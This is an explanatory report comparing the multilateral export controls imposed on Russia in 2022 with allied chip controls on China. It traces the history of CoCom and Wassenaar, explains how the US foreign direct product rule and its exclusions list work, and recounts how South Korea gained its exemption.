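# The export control coalition against Russia compared with allied chip controls on China

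## Export controls and how allies coordinate them

An export control is a rule that requires a government licence before certain goods, software or technology can be exported to a particular country or buyer, or for a particular use. Governments control exports of weapons and of dual-use items such as lasers, sensors and semiconductors, which have both civilian and military uses. When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States and more than thirty other governments imposed largely matching controls on technology exports to Russia. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of advanced chips and the machines used to make them. Only Japan and the Netherlands followed with significant controls of their own, which came months later and only partly matched the US ones. In both cases the United States worked outside the organisations through which Western governments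 had coordinated export controls since 1950.

### Items, buyers and uses

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces US controls on dual-use items. Its rules restrict exports by item, buyer or end use. A control list describes products by their technical characteristics, and the destination determines whether a listed product needs a licence. An exporter may need no licence to ship a product to one country and have almost no chance of getting one for another. The Entity List names organisations to which exports need a licence, which BIS usually refuses. This requirement covers everything under US jurisdiction, including ordinary goods that appear on no control list. End-use rules depend on what the buyer intends to do with the product, such as using it in a weapon.

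Export controls can target items, buyers or end uses, and each approach has a weakness. SWP, a foreign policy institute in Berlin, observed in 2023 that a radiation-hardened chip for satellites is plainly a defence article, but a chip from an electronics shop can also end up in a missile. An item list broad enough to cover ordinary chips stops much civilian trade. Lists of buyers are narrower but easy to get around. Tens of thousands of Chinese firms hold licences to supply China's military, and few of them appear on any US list. End-use rules depend on knowing what happens to a product after delivery, which US officials can check abroad only with local authorities' help.

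### Why one country's controls leak

How much a government needs allies to control exports depends on its aim. *Export Controls—International Coordination* (Casey, 2023), a Congressional Research Service report, separates three aims: denying a product to a foreign actor, keeping a country's own firms out of a trade, and signalling disapproval. A government can pursue the second and third largely alone, but denial depends more on allies. If US firms may no longer sell a product, a Chinese buyer can turn to a German firm that sells a similar one. If no German firm makes it, the buyer can still look for a German intermediary to buy the American product and send it on. Casey therefore describes unilateral controls as less effective, though they may still raise the price the target pays by removing one supplier.

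Export controls that other countries don't match can also hurt the firms they restrict, because a foreign competitor gains the sale and can spend the revenue on overtaking them. Satellites are the usual example. According to SWP, the United States imposed stricter controls on them than other countries did in 1999, and its share of the world market fell from 73 to 25 percent within a decade. The US Defense Department blamed the controls for helping to create foreign competitors, though Casey noted that some analysts dispute this. Congress has long accepted the general argument. Since 1969 it has required the executive branch to consider whether a product is available from foreign sources, and in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 it declared multilateral controls the most effective kind.

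In May 2019, BIS put Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment and smartphones, on the Entity List along with 68 of its foreign affiliates. US firms stood to lose tens of billions of dollars in sales, while their competitors abroad could still supply Huawei, and did. According to SWP, some US firms also had a reason to move production out of the country so they could keep selling legally.

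### The foreign direct product rule

The US responded by extending its own law to the foreign suppliers. US export rules cover American goods wherever they are, as well as foreign-made goods that contain more than a set share of controlled US content. The foreign direct product (FDP) rule goes further and applies US controls to goods made abroad with specified US technology, software or equipment, even if they contain no American parts.

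The rule existed before the Huawei case but applied narrowly. The law firm Wiley, in *Commerce Tightens Huawei Restrictions Aims to Close Loopholes*, explained that it applied only when both the US technology and the foreign product were controlled for national security reasons, which left out smartphones, mass-market chipsets and similar consumer goods. In May 2020 BIS amended the rule to tie it to a named buyer, and the amendment appeared in the Federal Register as *Export Administration Regulations* (2020).

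The amendment applied US rules at two stages, the design of a chip and its manufacture. If Huawei designs a chip with specified US software, the design is a direct product of that software and falls under US rules. If Huawei sends a design to a non-US foundry, a factory that makes chips for other companies, the finished chip falls under US rules when the foundry's equipment is itself the product of specified US technology and is essential to making or testing the chip. This applies even if Huawei used no US software for the design. The foundry then needs a licence from BIS before it can deliver the chip.

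This left a gap, because the rule covered only chips that Huawei had designed, and Huawei could still buy chips designed by other companies. BIS closed the gap three months later. The US Department of Commerce (2020), in *Commerce Department Further Restricts Huawei Access to U.S. Technology*, announced that the rule would now apply whenever a Huawei company on the Entity List was the buyer, intermediary or end user, or whenever the item would go into something that Huawei made or ordered. Foreign chips made with US technology were now as hard for Huawei to obtain as comparable American ones. On the same day, BIS added another 38 Huawei affiliates in 21 countries to the Entity List, which suggests how much updating a list of buyers needs.

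SWP judged that the FDP rule seriously hurt Huawei where the Entity List alone had not, although the company survived and was still building much of Germany's 5G network in 2023. The precedent mattered for both later cases because it showed that the United States could restrict a foreign factory's sales without the agreement of that factory's government, at least in a field where US suppliers are hard to avoid. Chips are such a field because US firms supply 42 percent of the world's chipmaking tools and almost all chip design software. The United States has no comparable hold over most industries. Even where it does, the rule gives foreign firms a reason to design American technology out of their products, and it gives their governments a grievance. An ally can instead adopt a matching control, which covers substantially the same items and targets under the ally's own law. This avoids the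 grievance, and the ally's own customs and licensing officers enforce the control. In 2022 the United States used the FDP rule against Russia and exempted countries that adopted matching controls.

### CoCom, 1950 to 1994

For most of the Cold War, Western governments agreed on export controls in advance through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom. Britain and France began negotiating with other European governments in 1949, and US officials were content to let them lead because they thought a European initiative was more likely to succeed. By January 1950, nine countries had agreed on lists of goods to withhold from the Soviet bloc. CoCom later grew to 17 members, consisting of most of NATO plus Japan and Australia.

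CoCom was an informal arrangement with no treaty and no means of enforcement, and each member wrote the agreed controls into its own law. It was also secret. The US government did not admit that the committee existed until 1953, when it was answering complaints in Congress that the allies were not doing their share. The members never published their shared lists, which scholars later reconstructed by comparing the national ones. Casey reported that several historians thought secrecy explained some of the early success, because a number of European governments could not have defended a public arrangement at home and all of them preferred to be able to deny it to Moscow.

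All changes to the lists required consensus. A government that wanted to allow a sale of the most sensitive goods to a communist country also had to request an exception, which any other member could veto. The United States requested the most exceptions and cast the most vetoes, and its partners noticed. A separate rule against undercutting barred a member from licensing a sale that another member had refused. The practical benefit of these rules was that a government that gave up a contract could be fairly confident that another member would not take it.

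It is debatable how voluntary the arrangement was. The Eisenhower administration told Congress in 1953 that the controls rested on mutual agreement, not American compulsion. But the Battle Act of 1951 had declared it US policy to withhold military, economic and financial aid from any country that did not embargo strategic goods to the Soviet bloc.

The members also disagreed about what the embargo was for. US policymakers often wanted to end all trade and hold back the whole Soviet economy, and between 1947 and 1952 US exports to Eastern Europe fell from $350 million a year to less than $10 million. The European members depended more on that trade. They accepted a broad embargo after the first Soviet atomic test and the outbreak of the Korean War, but by the mid-1950s they were pressing for shorter lists, and CoCom then mostly restricted items with a clear military purpose. It lasted through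 four decades of such disputes because its members saw a common military threat. Allies do not agree that China poses one. After the Soviet collapse, many members saw CoCom as an obstacle to bringing Russia into the world economy, and it ceased to exist on 31 March 1994.

### The Wassenaar Arrangement

The Wassenaar Arrangement, which replaced the Cold War export control body CoCom, began work in 1996. Russia, the former adversary, had joined the negotiations in September 1995 and was one of the 33 founding members. The arrangement's *About Us* page now lists 42 participating states, including Russia, Ukraine, India and the United States. The Elcano Royal Institute pointed out in *Multilateral export controls* that China has not joined.

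The members keep a common list of arms and another of dual-use items, and each agrees to control the listed items under national law. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, describes such commitments as politically but not legally binding. The founding text, reprinted in the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Basic Documents* (2015), leaves out nearly everything that had made CoCom effective. It says the arrangement "will not be directed against any state or group of states". Each country alone decides whether to allow an export. If one member refuses a sale, another may approve the same sale if it informs the rest within 60 days, and even this duty applies only to the more sensitive items. Members have to report only exports to non-members, so a member selling listed technology to Russia, which also belonged to the arrangement, did not have to report the sale.

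The Wassenaar Arrangement kept CoCom's requirement of consensus, so Russia, as one of its 42 members, can block changes to the control list. *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy*, a 2024 analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, estimates that adding a new technology to the list can take up to three years. The arrangement has no procedure for expelling a member, and creating one would require Russia's consent. The European Commission (2025) blamed Russia's behaviour for how few changes Wassenaar and the other control regimes made in 2024. In September 2025 the Commission added quantum computers, chipmaking equipment and advanced computing circuits to the EU's own list after Russia had blocked them at Wassenaar, as WorldECR (2025) reported in *EU moves to consolidate export control powers after Russia blocks multilateral agreements*.

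Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement still make routine updates to its control lists, but they do not agree on controls for the technologies at the centre of the dispute with China. The *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) reports that members revised entries on lasers, cameras and ceramic composites that year and dropped some temperature sensors. SWP's 2023 description of a "freeze" is therefore somewhat too strong.

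### Coordination without an institution

In February 2022, the United States and its allies had no organization they could use to coordinate export controls against Russia. CoCom had dissolved almost 28 years earlier, and Russia had a vote in the Wassenaar Arrangement.

China had no vote in the Wassenaar Arrangement, but the members had promised not to direct it against any state, and a ban on chips for one country does that. Members could have proposed controls on advanced chips and chipmaking tools for all destinations, but Russia could have blocked the proposal and had strong reason to by October 2022. Even if the proposal had passed, perhaps years later, each government could still have decided for itself whether to license sales to China. Building a new CoCom would not have been quick either. CSIS found that European governments were wary of any regime aimed openly at China, and many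 countries base their national law on the Wassenaar lists and would not want to lose them.

That left plurilateral coordination (agreement among a limited group of like-minded governments) in its loosest form, without a secretariat or a founding text. Casey recalled an earlier example, in which the United States and Japan coordinated controls on supercomputers from 1984 that went beyond CoCom's, and Canada joined later. Such arrangements have no membership roll or common list, so comparing them requires looking at what each government did.

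Measures of allied coordination include speed, the number of governments and scope. Speed is the time between a US control and the day an ally's own control takes legal effect. A reported understanding between governments does not count, because it does not yet stop shipments. The number of governments includes all those that adopted their own controls, with each EU member counted separately. This number can mislead by itself, since one government with the only maker of a machine on its territory may matter more than twenty that have none. Scope is the range of items controlled and the buyers and uses the controls apply to.

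The distribution of costs between US and allied firms is the hardest to establish. These costs include lost sales and retaliation by the target country. Casey found few empirical studies of what export controls cost an economy, and an earlier survey by the same research service put the static losses to the United States at anywhere from 0.007 to 0.2 percent of GDP. Because that range is so wide, sales figures for particular firms and data on trade between particular countries are better evidence than any national total.

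## Russia, February to April 2022: how the coalition was assembled

By early 2022 the United States and the European Union already had a forum for coordinating export controls, the Trade and Technology Council. They had created it in June 2021, and it first met in Pittsburgh that September. One of its ten working groups dealt with export controls. Kendler (2022), the US assistant secretary of commerce for export administration, listed that group's tasks in *Keynote Remarks of Assistant Secretary Thea D. Rozman Kendler*, a speech given on 30 March 2022, five weeks into the war. Officials would consult each other on new rules, exchange information about risks, licensing and enforcement, and bring their approaches to sensitive dual-use technologies closer together.

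The group started with routine business. In October 2021 the two sides met companies online, and BIS then collected 30 written comments totalling more than 300 pages. The companies preferred multilateral controls to unilateral ones and wanted US and EU policy to match. They also complained that the reach of US rules into Europe discouraged European firms from working with American ones. The concerns the two sides had recorded at Pittsburgh fitted China at least as well as Russia. They included economic coercion and "civil-military fusion", Beijing's policy of making civilian technology available to its armed forces.

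### Preparations in Brussels and Washington

By January 2022 both sides were planning for a Russian attack. That month an EU diplomat was already outlining possible penalties, including an export ban, according to *When the body bags are coming out of Ukraine*, an Associated Press account of the negotiations (Boak, 2022). EU members had been consulting for months and had experience from maintaining joint sanctions since Russia occupied parts of the Donbas in 2014.

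*International Alignments for the Export Controls on Russia* (Takayama, 2022), a commentary from the Japan Institute of International Affairs, describes how the European Commission chose its measures. The Commission ran several simulations, including one of a full embargo, and considered Russia's dependence on the G7 countries when choosing which items to control. Denis Redonnet, the Commission's chief trade enforcement officer, stressed that the EU had worked out its new controls in a matter of weeks.

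The main American threat was public by 23 January, when the Washington Post reported, in an article that Casey cites, that the United States might use a novel export control to damage Russia's strategic industries. This was the foreign direct product rule, which BIS had so far used most prominently against Huawei. On 9 February the law firm Akin Gump, in *US Government Clarifies, Reorganizes and Renames Descriptions of How Foreign-Produced Items Outside* (2022), told clients that the Commerce Department had reorganised its four existing rules of this kind, which had been unnamed and in different parts of the regulations. The firm also noted that the department was considering new restrictions on Russia.

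### The February talks

In February Kendler and colleagues from the Treasury travelled to London, Brussels, Paris and Berlin for meetings that often lasted six hours. Matthew Borman, a deputy assistant secretary at BIS, spent the following week in Brussels settling the remaining issues.

European governments were reluctant to accept some of the bans Washington proposed, because their companies would lose several billion dollars a year in Russian revenue. The United States had less to lose, as it supplied only about 5 percent of Russia's imports. When the talks deadlocked, the American negotiators put Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo on the phone. Raimondo told the Associated Press that she had warned her counterparts how a refusal would look once the war had begun and the dead were coming home: "you're not going to want to be a holdout." She attributed the agreement and its speed to the threat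 of an imminent attack.

Boak reported that every government signed on before the invasion. This account came largely from US officials who had reason to present the talks as a success, but the public record supports it. The first US rule on Russia, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Sanctions Against Russia Under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR)* (2022), has docket number 220215-0048. A later rule that BIS filed on 4 March is numbered 220304-0069, so the first six digits look like a date. If they are, BIS had the Russia rule on file by 15 February, nine days before the invasion. The rule took effect on 24 February, the day of the invasion, and in it BIS named 32 governments that had committed to similar controls, which it is very unlikely to have recruited in a day.

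The allies did not agree on every measure in advance. US officials waited until after the invasion to propose freezing the foreign assets of Russia's central bank, because they feared that Russia would move the money if it heard of the plan. The Europeans agreed almost at once. Export controls were harder to improvise, because each government had to decide which products to restrict and then write the restrictions into its own law. Energy was a harder matter, since Germany and Italy depended heavily on Russian supplies. Economists cited by Boak estimated that EU countries paid Russia more than €13.3 billion for oil, gas and coal in the first three weeks of the war. The export controls did not cover these imports.

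European officials gave the Trade and Technology Council much of the credit for the speed of the agreement. Valdis Dombrovskis, a Commission vice-president, told the European Parliament that the response would not have been "as fast and smooth" without the trust the council had built. Stavros Lambrinidis, the EU's ambassador in Washington, said that the key people could just call each other. Takayama agrees that the council played a key role.

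But Britain, Canada, Japan, Australia and New Zealand had no seat on the council, and all five were on the first US list. Kendler's team negotiated remotely with the last four and with South Korea. Takayama himself points out that the Indo-Pacific had no adequate forum for such talks. Japan and the United States had agreed on a commercial partnership in November 2021, but the meeting at which the partnership's officials discussed export controls took place on 8 April 2022, six weeks after the invasion. The council probably saved time in Brussels, but a seat on it cannot have been a condition for joining the coalition. In a profile of Borman by the Service to America Medals, an awards programme for US civil servants, the US ambassador to the EU, Mark Gitenstein, said that Borman had assembled the coalition "from scratch".

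### The four elements of the controls

Kendler said the controls had four elements. The first covered items on the lists of the four multilateral control regimes: the Wassenaar Arrangement and three others for nuclear, chemical and biological, and missile technology. BIS already had a presumption of denial for most licences to export these items to Russia, adopted in response to Moscow's use of chemical weapons to poison Russian nationals. It now replaced the presumption with a policy of denial. Kendler said that all 33 partners at the time had done the same. They needed little legal change to do this, because they already required licences for these goods and only had to stop granting them.

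The second element covered Russian military buyers. BIS moved 45 of them from a narrower list to the Entity List, added two more and revised the entries for another two. According to CNAS (2022), a Washington think tank, exporters could no longer send these organisations anything except food and medicine, not even pencils or toothbrushes. The allies' approaches differed most on this element. Some drew up their own lists, while others relied on financial sanctions to stop the trade. Japan, which had never before named particular organisations as targets of its export controls, had named 130 by 25 March.

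For the third element, BIS picked 52 categories of less sensitive products, used in defence, aerospace and aviation, that could still help Russia's armed forces. It applied the same policy of denial to them. Until then only the United States had controlled these items, under an anti-terrorism heading, so the allies needed new controls for goods their companies had been free to sell. The EU adopted the list as its "Advanced Technology List". Many of the products are ordinary. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) gave the example of parts for civil aircraft, which had generally not needed a licence for Russia before.

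The fourth element was the foreign direct product rule. BIS had never applied it to a whole country, and it now wrote one version for Russia and a stricter one for the Russian military. In March it extended both to Belarus. The bureau expected the countrywide version to add 2,000 licence applications a year, compared with 350 from the wider licence requirement for goods already under US jurisdiction. The allies did not need to copy this rule. BIS exempted countries with matching controls, since their own laws would already cover what their factories made.

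As exceptions to the policy of denial, BIS would consider licence applications case by case for flight safety, maritime safety, humanitarian needs and government cooperation in space. It would do the same for shipments to Russian subsidiaries of companies from the United States and a group of friendly countries, which spared some Western firms part of the cost.

The United States sometimes followed its allies. Lambrinidis recalled that when the EU banned Airbus from sending aircraft and spare parts to Russia, the US government imposed similar measures on Boeing. Governments also restricted many other goods during 2022, but Casey found that they had not explicitly coordinated these controls, so their lists differed. A year after the invasion, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) widened its restrictions on industrial and luxury goods to bring them closer to those its allies already had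 in place, as it explained in *Commerce Imposes Additional Export Restrictions in Response to Russia's Brutal War* (2023). BIS added 322 customs codes for industrial goods and 276 luxury items, according to a law firm's summary in the National Law Review.

### How the membership grew

The US government calls the group the Global Export Control Coalition. Its closest equivalent to a membership list is the Russia Exclusions List, which names the countries that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) exempts from the foreign direct product rules for Russia. *Supplement No. 3 to Part 746* (BIS, 2022) gives the list with a Federal Register citation for each country. BIS added the countries in four rounds.

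| In effect | Printed in the Federal Register | Governments added | Total on the list | Total with the United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 February 2022 | 3 March 2022 | The 27 EU members, Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, United Kingdom | 32 | 33 |
| 4 March 2022 | 10 March 2022 | South Korea | 33 | 34 |
| 8 April 2022 | 12 April 2022 | Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway, Switzerland | 37 | 38 |
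| 24 February 2023 | 27 February 2023 | Taiwan | 38 | 39 |

All 38 have full exemptions, although the rules also allow partial ones. There were fewer than 38 separate decisions, because the 27 EU members act on sanctions through common EU law. If the EU is counted as one party, the coalition consists of the United States and 12 others. Each EU member could still have blocked the common decision.

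South Korea had not sanctioned Russia over Crimea in 2014. On the day of the 2022 invasion, President Moon Jae-in announced that his country would join the sanctions, but this was too late for the first US list. The South Korean trade minister, Yeo Han-koo, met his US counterpart on 3 March. According to KED Global, a Korean business news site, his ministry announced the next day that South Korea had won an exemption because Washington considered its controls "well-aligned" with international standards. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put the change into effect the same day. In its *Commerce Announces the Republic of Korea's Partnership on Export Controls for Russia* (2022), Kendler called the country's participation critical.

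The four countries added in April, Norway, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Switzerland, closed gaps in Europe. They trade closely with the EU but are not members, so the EU's controls did not bind them. Taiwan, the world's main producer of advanced chips, joined last, on the first anniversary of the invasion.

### Commitments and laws in force

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) required only a commitment to matching controls before listing a country, so a country on the list did not necessarily have them in force on the date shown. In the first rule, BIS stated that some listed countries had not yet implemented the controls they had promised, but it did not identify them.

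South Korea shows how wide the gap could be between a partner's announced controls and those of the United States. On 28 February, its government decided to restrict exports of items on the multilateral export control regimes' lists, but it promised only to start considering controls on semiconductors and the other products that the United States had added. Four days later, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) granted South Korea the full exemption. BIS's *Addition to the List of Countries Excluded From Certain License Requirements* (2022) gives the reason as South Korea's "commitment to implement" similar controls.

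Japan moved faster, but the dates usually given for its controls are also when they were decided, rather than when they took effect. On 23 February, before the full invasion, the government announced trade restrictions on the two Russian-backed breakaway regions in eastern Ukraine. On 25 February its trade ministry followed with restrictions on exports to Russia of regime-listed items, general-purpose goods such as integrated circuits, and products for oil refining. Enforcement could come well after an announcement. Tokyo announced a ban on luxury exports on 16 March and enforced it 20 days later, from 5 April.

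In her speech on 30 March, 34 days after the US rule took effect, Kendler said that the 33 partners had imposed the denial policy for regime-listed items and adopted the list of 52 further categories. If she was right, the slowest partner took less than five weeks to do so. She was describing her own work, though, and "adopted" may include decisions that had not yet taken effect. US officials used such words loosely. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Announces Addition of Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway, and Switzerland* (2022), Raimondo welcomed the four countries' "commitment", while Kendler referred to the controls they "have implemented".

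The US list errs in the other direction for Taiwan, which BIS added about ten months after Taiwan's first controls. Taiwanese authorities had monitored exports to Russia closely since 1 March 2022, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. In April and May they extended their controls to 57 products, including sensors, lasers and aerospace goods. On 4 January 2023 they added 52 more entries, including computer-controlled lathes and other machine tools, with immediate effect, according to the Ministry of Economic Affairs' *MOEA expands list of export control items to Russia and Belarus* (2023). BIS added Taiwan to its list seven weeks later.

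### Why the counts differ

Published counts of the coalition mostly range from 33 to 39, mainly because they refer to different dates and some include the United States. Takayama's count of 33 for the day of the invasion is the first list plus the United States. Kendler's count of 33 partners at the end of March includes South Korea but not the United States. Elsewhere in the same speech, she spoke of a coalition of 34. In April, BIS announced that 37 countries were now exempt, and Takayama added the United States to make 38.

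In *Remarks by Deputy Secretary of Commerce Don Graves*, delivered about eight months into the war, Graves spoke of "38 like-minded partners". Taiwan was not yet on the list, so he was either including the United States or counting Taiwan early. The total of 39 appears in guidance that the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom issued in September 2023, as summarised in Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Trade Patterns, Products of Concern Identified for Russia Export Controls Evasion*. Casey's figure of 37, published the same month, is the total for April 2022. The Borman profile gives 36, which matches no stage of the list.

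The number to compare with the China controls is how many governments joined the United States. It was 37 by mid-April 2022 and has been 38 since February 2023.

### Singapore's narrower controls

Singapore restricted exports to Russia within days of the invasion but had never been on the US list as of the November 2024 version. Its foreign minister told parliament on 28 February 2022 that the country would act "in concert with many other like-minded countries". The Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the details on 5 March in *Sanctions and Restrictions Against Russia in Response to its Invasion of Ukraine* (2022). The ministry explained that Russia had vetoed a Security Council resolution on the attack, and that a small state could not accept the violation of another state's sovereignty. Singapore also imposed financial measures, including an asset freeze on four Russian banks.

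Singapore's export controls were strict but covered less than the American ones. Singapore would reject every application to send Russia anything on its military list, or anything in three categories of its dual-use list: electronics, computers, and telecommunications and information security. The first US rule covered those three and four more, for sensors and lasers, navigation equipment, marine technology and aerospace. Singapore chose its categories to withhold weapons and tools for offensive cyber operations, while the United States was also trying to weaken Russian industry. *Minister for Foreign Affairs Dr Vivian Balakrishnan's Written Reply to Parliamentary Question* (Balakrishnan, 2022) described the same scope on 9 May, so Singapore had not widened the controls in the two months since.

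Because Singapore is not on the exclusions list, the US foreign direct product rules for Russia apply to goods made in its factories. Kendler said in March that where a partner was unlikely to adopt matching controls, BIS was explaining to the government and companies there how the US rules would affect them. She did not name the countries.

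## The exemption from US foreign-product rules that rewarded matching

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) exempted countries with matching controls from its foreign direct product rules for Russia. A government that promised to control its own exporters could therefore spare them US licensing for much of their business. The exemption's value to a hesitant government depends on what the rules covered and which US controls still applied to exempted countries.

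### Two rules for foreign-made goods

The countrywide rule sets one test for the product and another for its destination. A foreign-made product meets the first test if it is the direct product of US software or technology listed in any of seven categories of the US control list, which include electronics and computers. It also meets the first test if the plant that made it, or a major piece of that plant's equipment, is the direct product of such software or technology. The product meets the second test if the seller knows that it is going to Russia, or that it will become part of equipment made in or bound for Russia. A product that meets both tests needs a BIS licence, unless it is too simple to fall under a specific entry on the control list.

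Sellers cannot escape the second test by not asking questions. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explained in *Frequently Asked Questions Foreign Direct Product (FDP) and De Minimus Rules* (2022) that "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, which officials may infer from a seller's wilful avoidance of the facts. By the time BIS issued this guidance in May, it had widened the countrywide rule from seven categories of software and technology to all ten.

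The stricter rule covers sales involving particular Russian military organisations, of which BIS named 49 on the first day. It included all ten categories of the control list from the start, and it also covers products not on the list, with a few exceptions such as food and medicine. As under the final Huawei rule, a product sold to someone else also needs a licence if it will go into something that a named organisation makes or orders. BIS considers some applications case by case under the countrywide rule, but its policy under the military rule is to refuse them all. In September 2022 BIS extended the military rule to organisations outside Russia (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2022). It could then name a company in a third country that supplied the Russian armed forces, and foreign factories would need a US licence to sell to that company.

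### What the exemption lifts

Exports from countries on the Russia Exclusions List are exempt from both foreign-product rules. The exemption depends on where the goods are exported from, not on which company owns them, so a German firm still needs the US licence to export from a factory in an unlisted country.

The exemption also changes how exporters count American parts. A foreign product falls under US rules if controlled US content makes up more than 25 percent of its value. For products going to Russia, basic chips and similar low-level items mostly did not count towards that share until BIS began requiring a licence to send them there. In an example from the law firm ArentFox Schiff, a basic American chip in a device bound for Russia counts as controlled content if the device is made in China, but not if it is made in Finland. If such chips made up 30 percent of the device's value,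 the Chinese exporter would be over the limit and might need a US licence, while the Finnish exporter would have no controlled content to declare. The concession covers only items that the United States controls solely for anti-terrorism reasons, along with certain civil aircraft parts, so more sensitive American components count wherever the product is made.

American goods remain subject to US export controls wherever they are. A German distributor that wants to resell a US-made chip to Russia needs permission from both BIS and the German authorities.

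### One chip, four shipments

The table shows whose licence a seller needs, once the rules are fully in force, to sell an ordinary microcontroller to a civilian company in Russia. The microcontroller, a cheap chip that runs a machine, is made outside the United States but designed with American software. In this example, both the chip and the software are in the electronics category of the US control list.

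| Where the chip leaves from | US licence | Local licence |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, on the list since February 2022 | Not needed | German, under EU controls |
| Malaysia, not on the list | Needed, and BIS normally refuses | Whatever Malaysian law requires |
| Taiwan, before 24 February 2023 | Needed, and BIS normally refuses | Taiwanese as well, once Taiwan's own controls cover the chip |
| Taiwan, from 24 February 2023 | Not needed | Taiwanese |

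The exemption changes who decides on a sale, which law applies and who investigates a violation. It leaves the German seller no freer to supply Russia than the Malaysian one, because Germany has joined the policy of denial and its own officials should refuse the sale.

If the Malaysian company instead sends the chip to a German machine builder, knowing that the finished machine will go to Russia, it needs a BIS licence for the shipment to Germany. BIS wrote the requirement to cover exports to "any destination" because production often passes through several countries.

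For a year, Taiwan's exporters could need two licences for one sale, until Taiwan was added to the list of exempt countries. By then, being listed also brought a broader exemption than it had in 2022, because BIS had begun to exempt the same countries from a similar rule on goods for Iran. ArentFox Schiff's *What You Need to Know about the New Russia/Belarus Sanctions, Export Controls* called the change a "huge relief" for Taiwan.

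### An exemption granted on trust

Some of the first 32 countries had only promised matching controls when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) exempted them. Neither the section that creates the exemption nor the list of exempted countries set a deadline for adopting those controls. In May 2022, BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions Excluded Countries* (2022) still attributed the exemption to "their commitment".

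A grace period made this less risky. Foreign-made goods already on their way to Russia by 26 March to fill an actual order could continue without the new licence, so the two foreign-product rules would have stopped few shipments from any country in the first 30 days. An ally could spend that month writing its own controls, and few goods would get through that the United States would otherwise have blocked. The exception was goods controlled because of their American content, whose grace period ended on 24 February.

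The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also needed the controls the allies were promising, because their laws could cover products that US rules could not. When it exempted South Korea, BIS pointed out that many countries had built aerospace industries that did not necessarily rely on American technology. Kevin Wolf, who ran US export administration under President Obama, described a further problem in evidence to the British Parliament published by CSET (2022), a research centre at Georgetown University. He called US controls on small commercial items "extraordinarily difficult to enforce" when the items came from countries that did not regulate them. Before 2022, he added, allies had been reluctant to control products outside the multilateral lists, or had lacked the legal power to do it. The exemption got them to start, which was worth more to Washington than the licence applications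 it gave up.

### South Korea, 24 February to 26 March 2022

South Korea is the best test of whether the exemption pushed governments to join, because BIS left it off the first list and added it eight days later. It was a reluctant participant. *Seoul Searching* (Hess and Hong 2023), a study for the Foreign Policy Research Institute, found that South Korea's foreign policy establishment had spent the years after 2014 considering how to work around Western sanctions on Russia. South Korean officials still stressed the value of cooperation with Moscow even when the 2022 invasion was imminent.

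On 24 February South Korea's trade ministry opened a "Russia Desk" to tell companies whether the coming US controls would cover their products. Four days later the government restricted the items on the multilateral lists but put off a decision on the other items the US controlled. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Korean Government's Decision Regarding Situation in Ukraine* (2022) described these as 57 "low-specification items unilaterally controlled by the U.S.", among them microelectronics, sensors and aircraft components. Without restrictions on these items, South Korea's controls did not match those of the US. The foreign ministry informed Washington of the decision through diplomatic channels.

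Talks in Washington began the same day. According to Kim's account in the newspaper Asia Economy, *The Urgent Backstory of the FDPR Exception*, a vice minister of finance was in London when the US Treasury offered him a meeting on sanctions at short notice. He flew to Washington and met with Deputy Secretary Wally Adeyemo for nearly an hour. The trade ministry then discussed the technical questions with the Commerce Department.

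On 3 March the trade ministry disclosed the American answer, which was that a country had to implement controls similar to those of the United States and its partners to be exempt. Lee, in *Ministry of Industry Discloses US Commerce Department's Position*, also for Asia Economy, took this to mean that Seoul's controls were not yet strict enough and that an exemption looked difficult. The trade minister, Yeo Han-koo, cut short a trip to Mexico and left for Washington.

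The same US reply eased some of the exporters' worst fears. BIS confirmed that smartphones, cars and washing machines were in principle exempt as consumer goods, even from a country not on the list, as long as the customer was not the Russian military. It would also consider shipments to Korean companies' subsidiaries in Russia case by case. Hess and Hong list cars, car parts and home appliances among South Korea's main exports to Russia, its tenth-largest trading partner before the war. Much of that trade was therefore safe from the US rule before Yeo reached Washington. Chip and electronics companies remained exposed. Moon reports in *Joseon and Seokhwasa Also "Closely Monitoring Possibility of Secondary FDPR Damage"* that shipbuilders and petrochemical firms were also watching for secondary damage.

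Yeo met Deputy Commerce Secretary Don Graves and White House officials later on 3 March and reached an agreement. *US Includes Korea in FDPR Exemption Countries* (Lee, 2022) reported that the United States would add South Korea to the list within days and that South Korea would then raise its controls to a similar level.

In its rule of 4 March, which granted the exemption, BIS credited South Korea with a commitment on Belarus as well as Russia. South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs announced the decision to control exports to Belarus two days later, in *MOFA Spokesperson's Statement on Korean Government's Decision on Export Control Measures* (2022). South Korea announced the controls on the 57 items on 24 March and began applying them on 26 March, 22 days after the exemption, according to Global Trade Alert's database entry *Republic of Korea* (2022).

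That was also the last day of the American grace period. The trade ministry said it had timed the controls to remove "any gaps in Korea-U.S. enforcement schedules" (quoted in Kaul, 2022, *South Korea places restrictions on export of 57 non-strategic items to Russia*). South Korea kept its promise, and in April 2023 it expanded the list from 57 items to 798.

### Courtesy or threat

US officials presented the exemption as a courtesy to governments that were already convinced. Kendler said her team had considered industry's complaints about the reach of US rules when designing it, and called those rules "unnecessary" where a partner applied similar controls. That account fits the first 32 countries, whose governments had agreed to act before the rule came out. But it had been public since January that the US might use the foreign direct product rule, so European negotiators did not need an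 explicit threat to know what their companies would face if the talks failed.

The South Korean case better supports the idea of a threat. President Moon Jae-in's government had postponed a decision on the 57 items, but gave way within days of learning that the exemption depended on matching US controls. Yeo said afterwards that the agreement had eased uncertainty for Korean companies. The choice of 26 March also suggests that his ministry was working to the American timetable.

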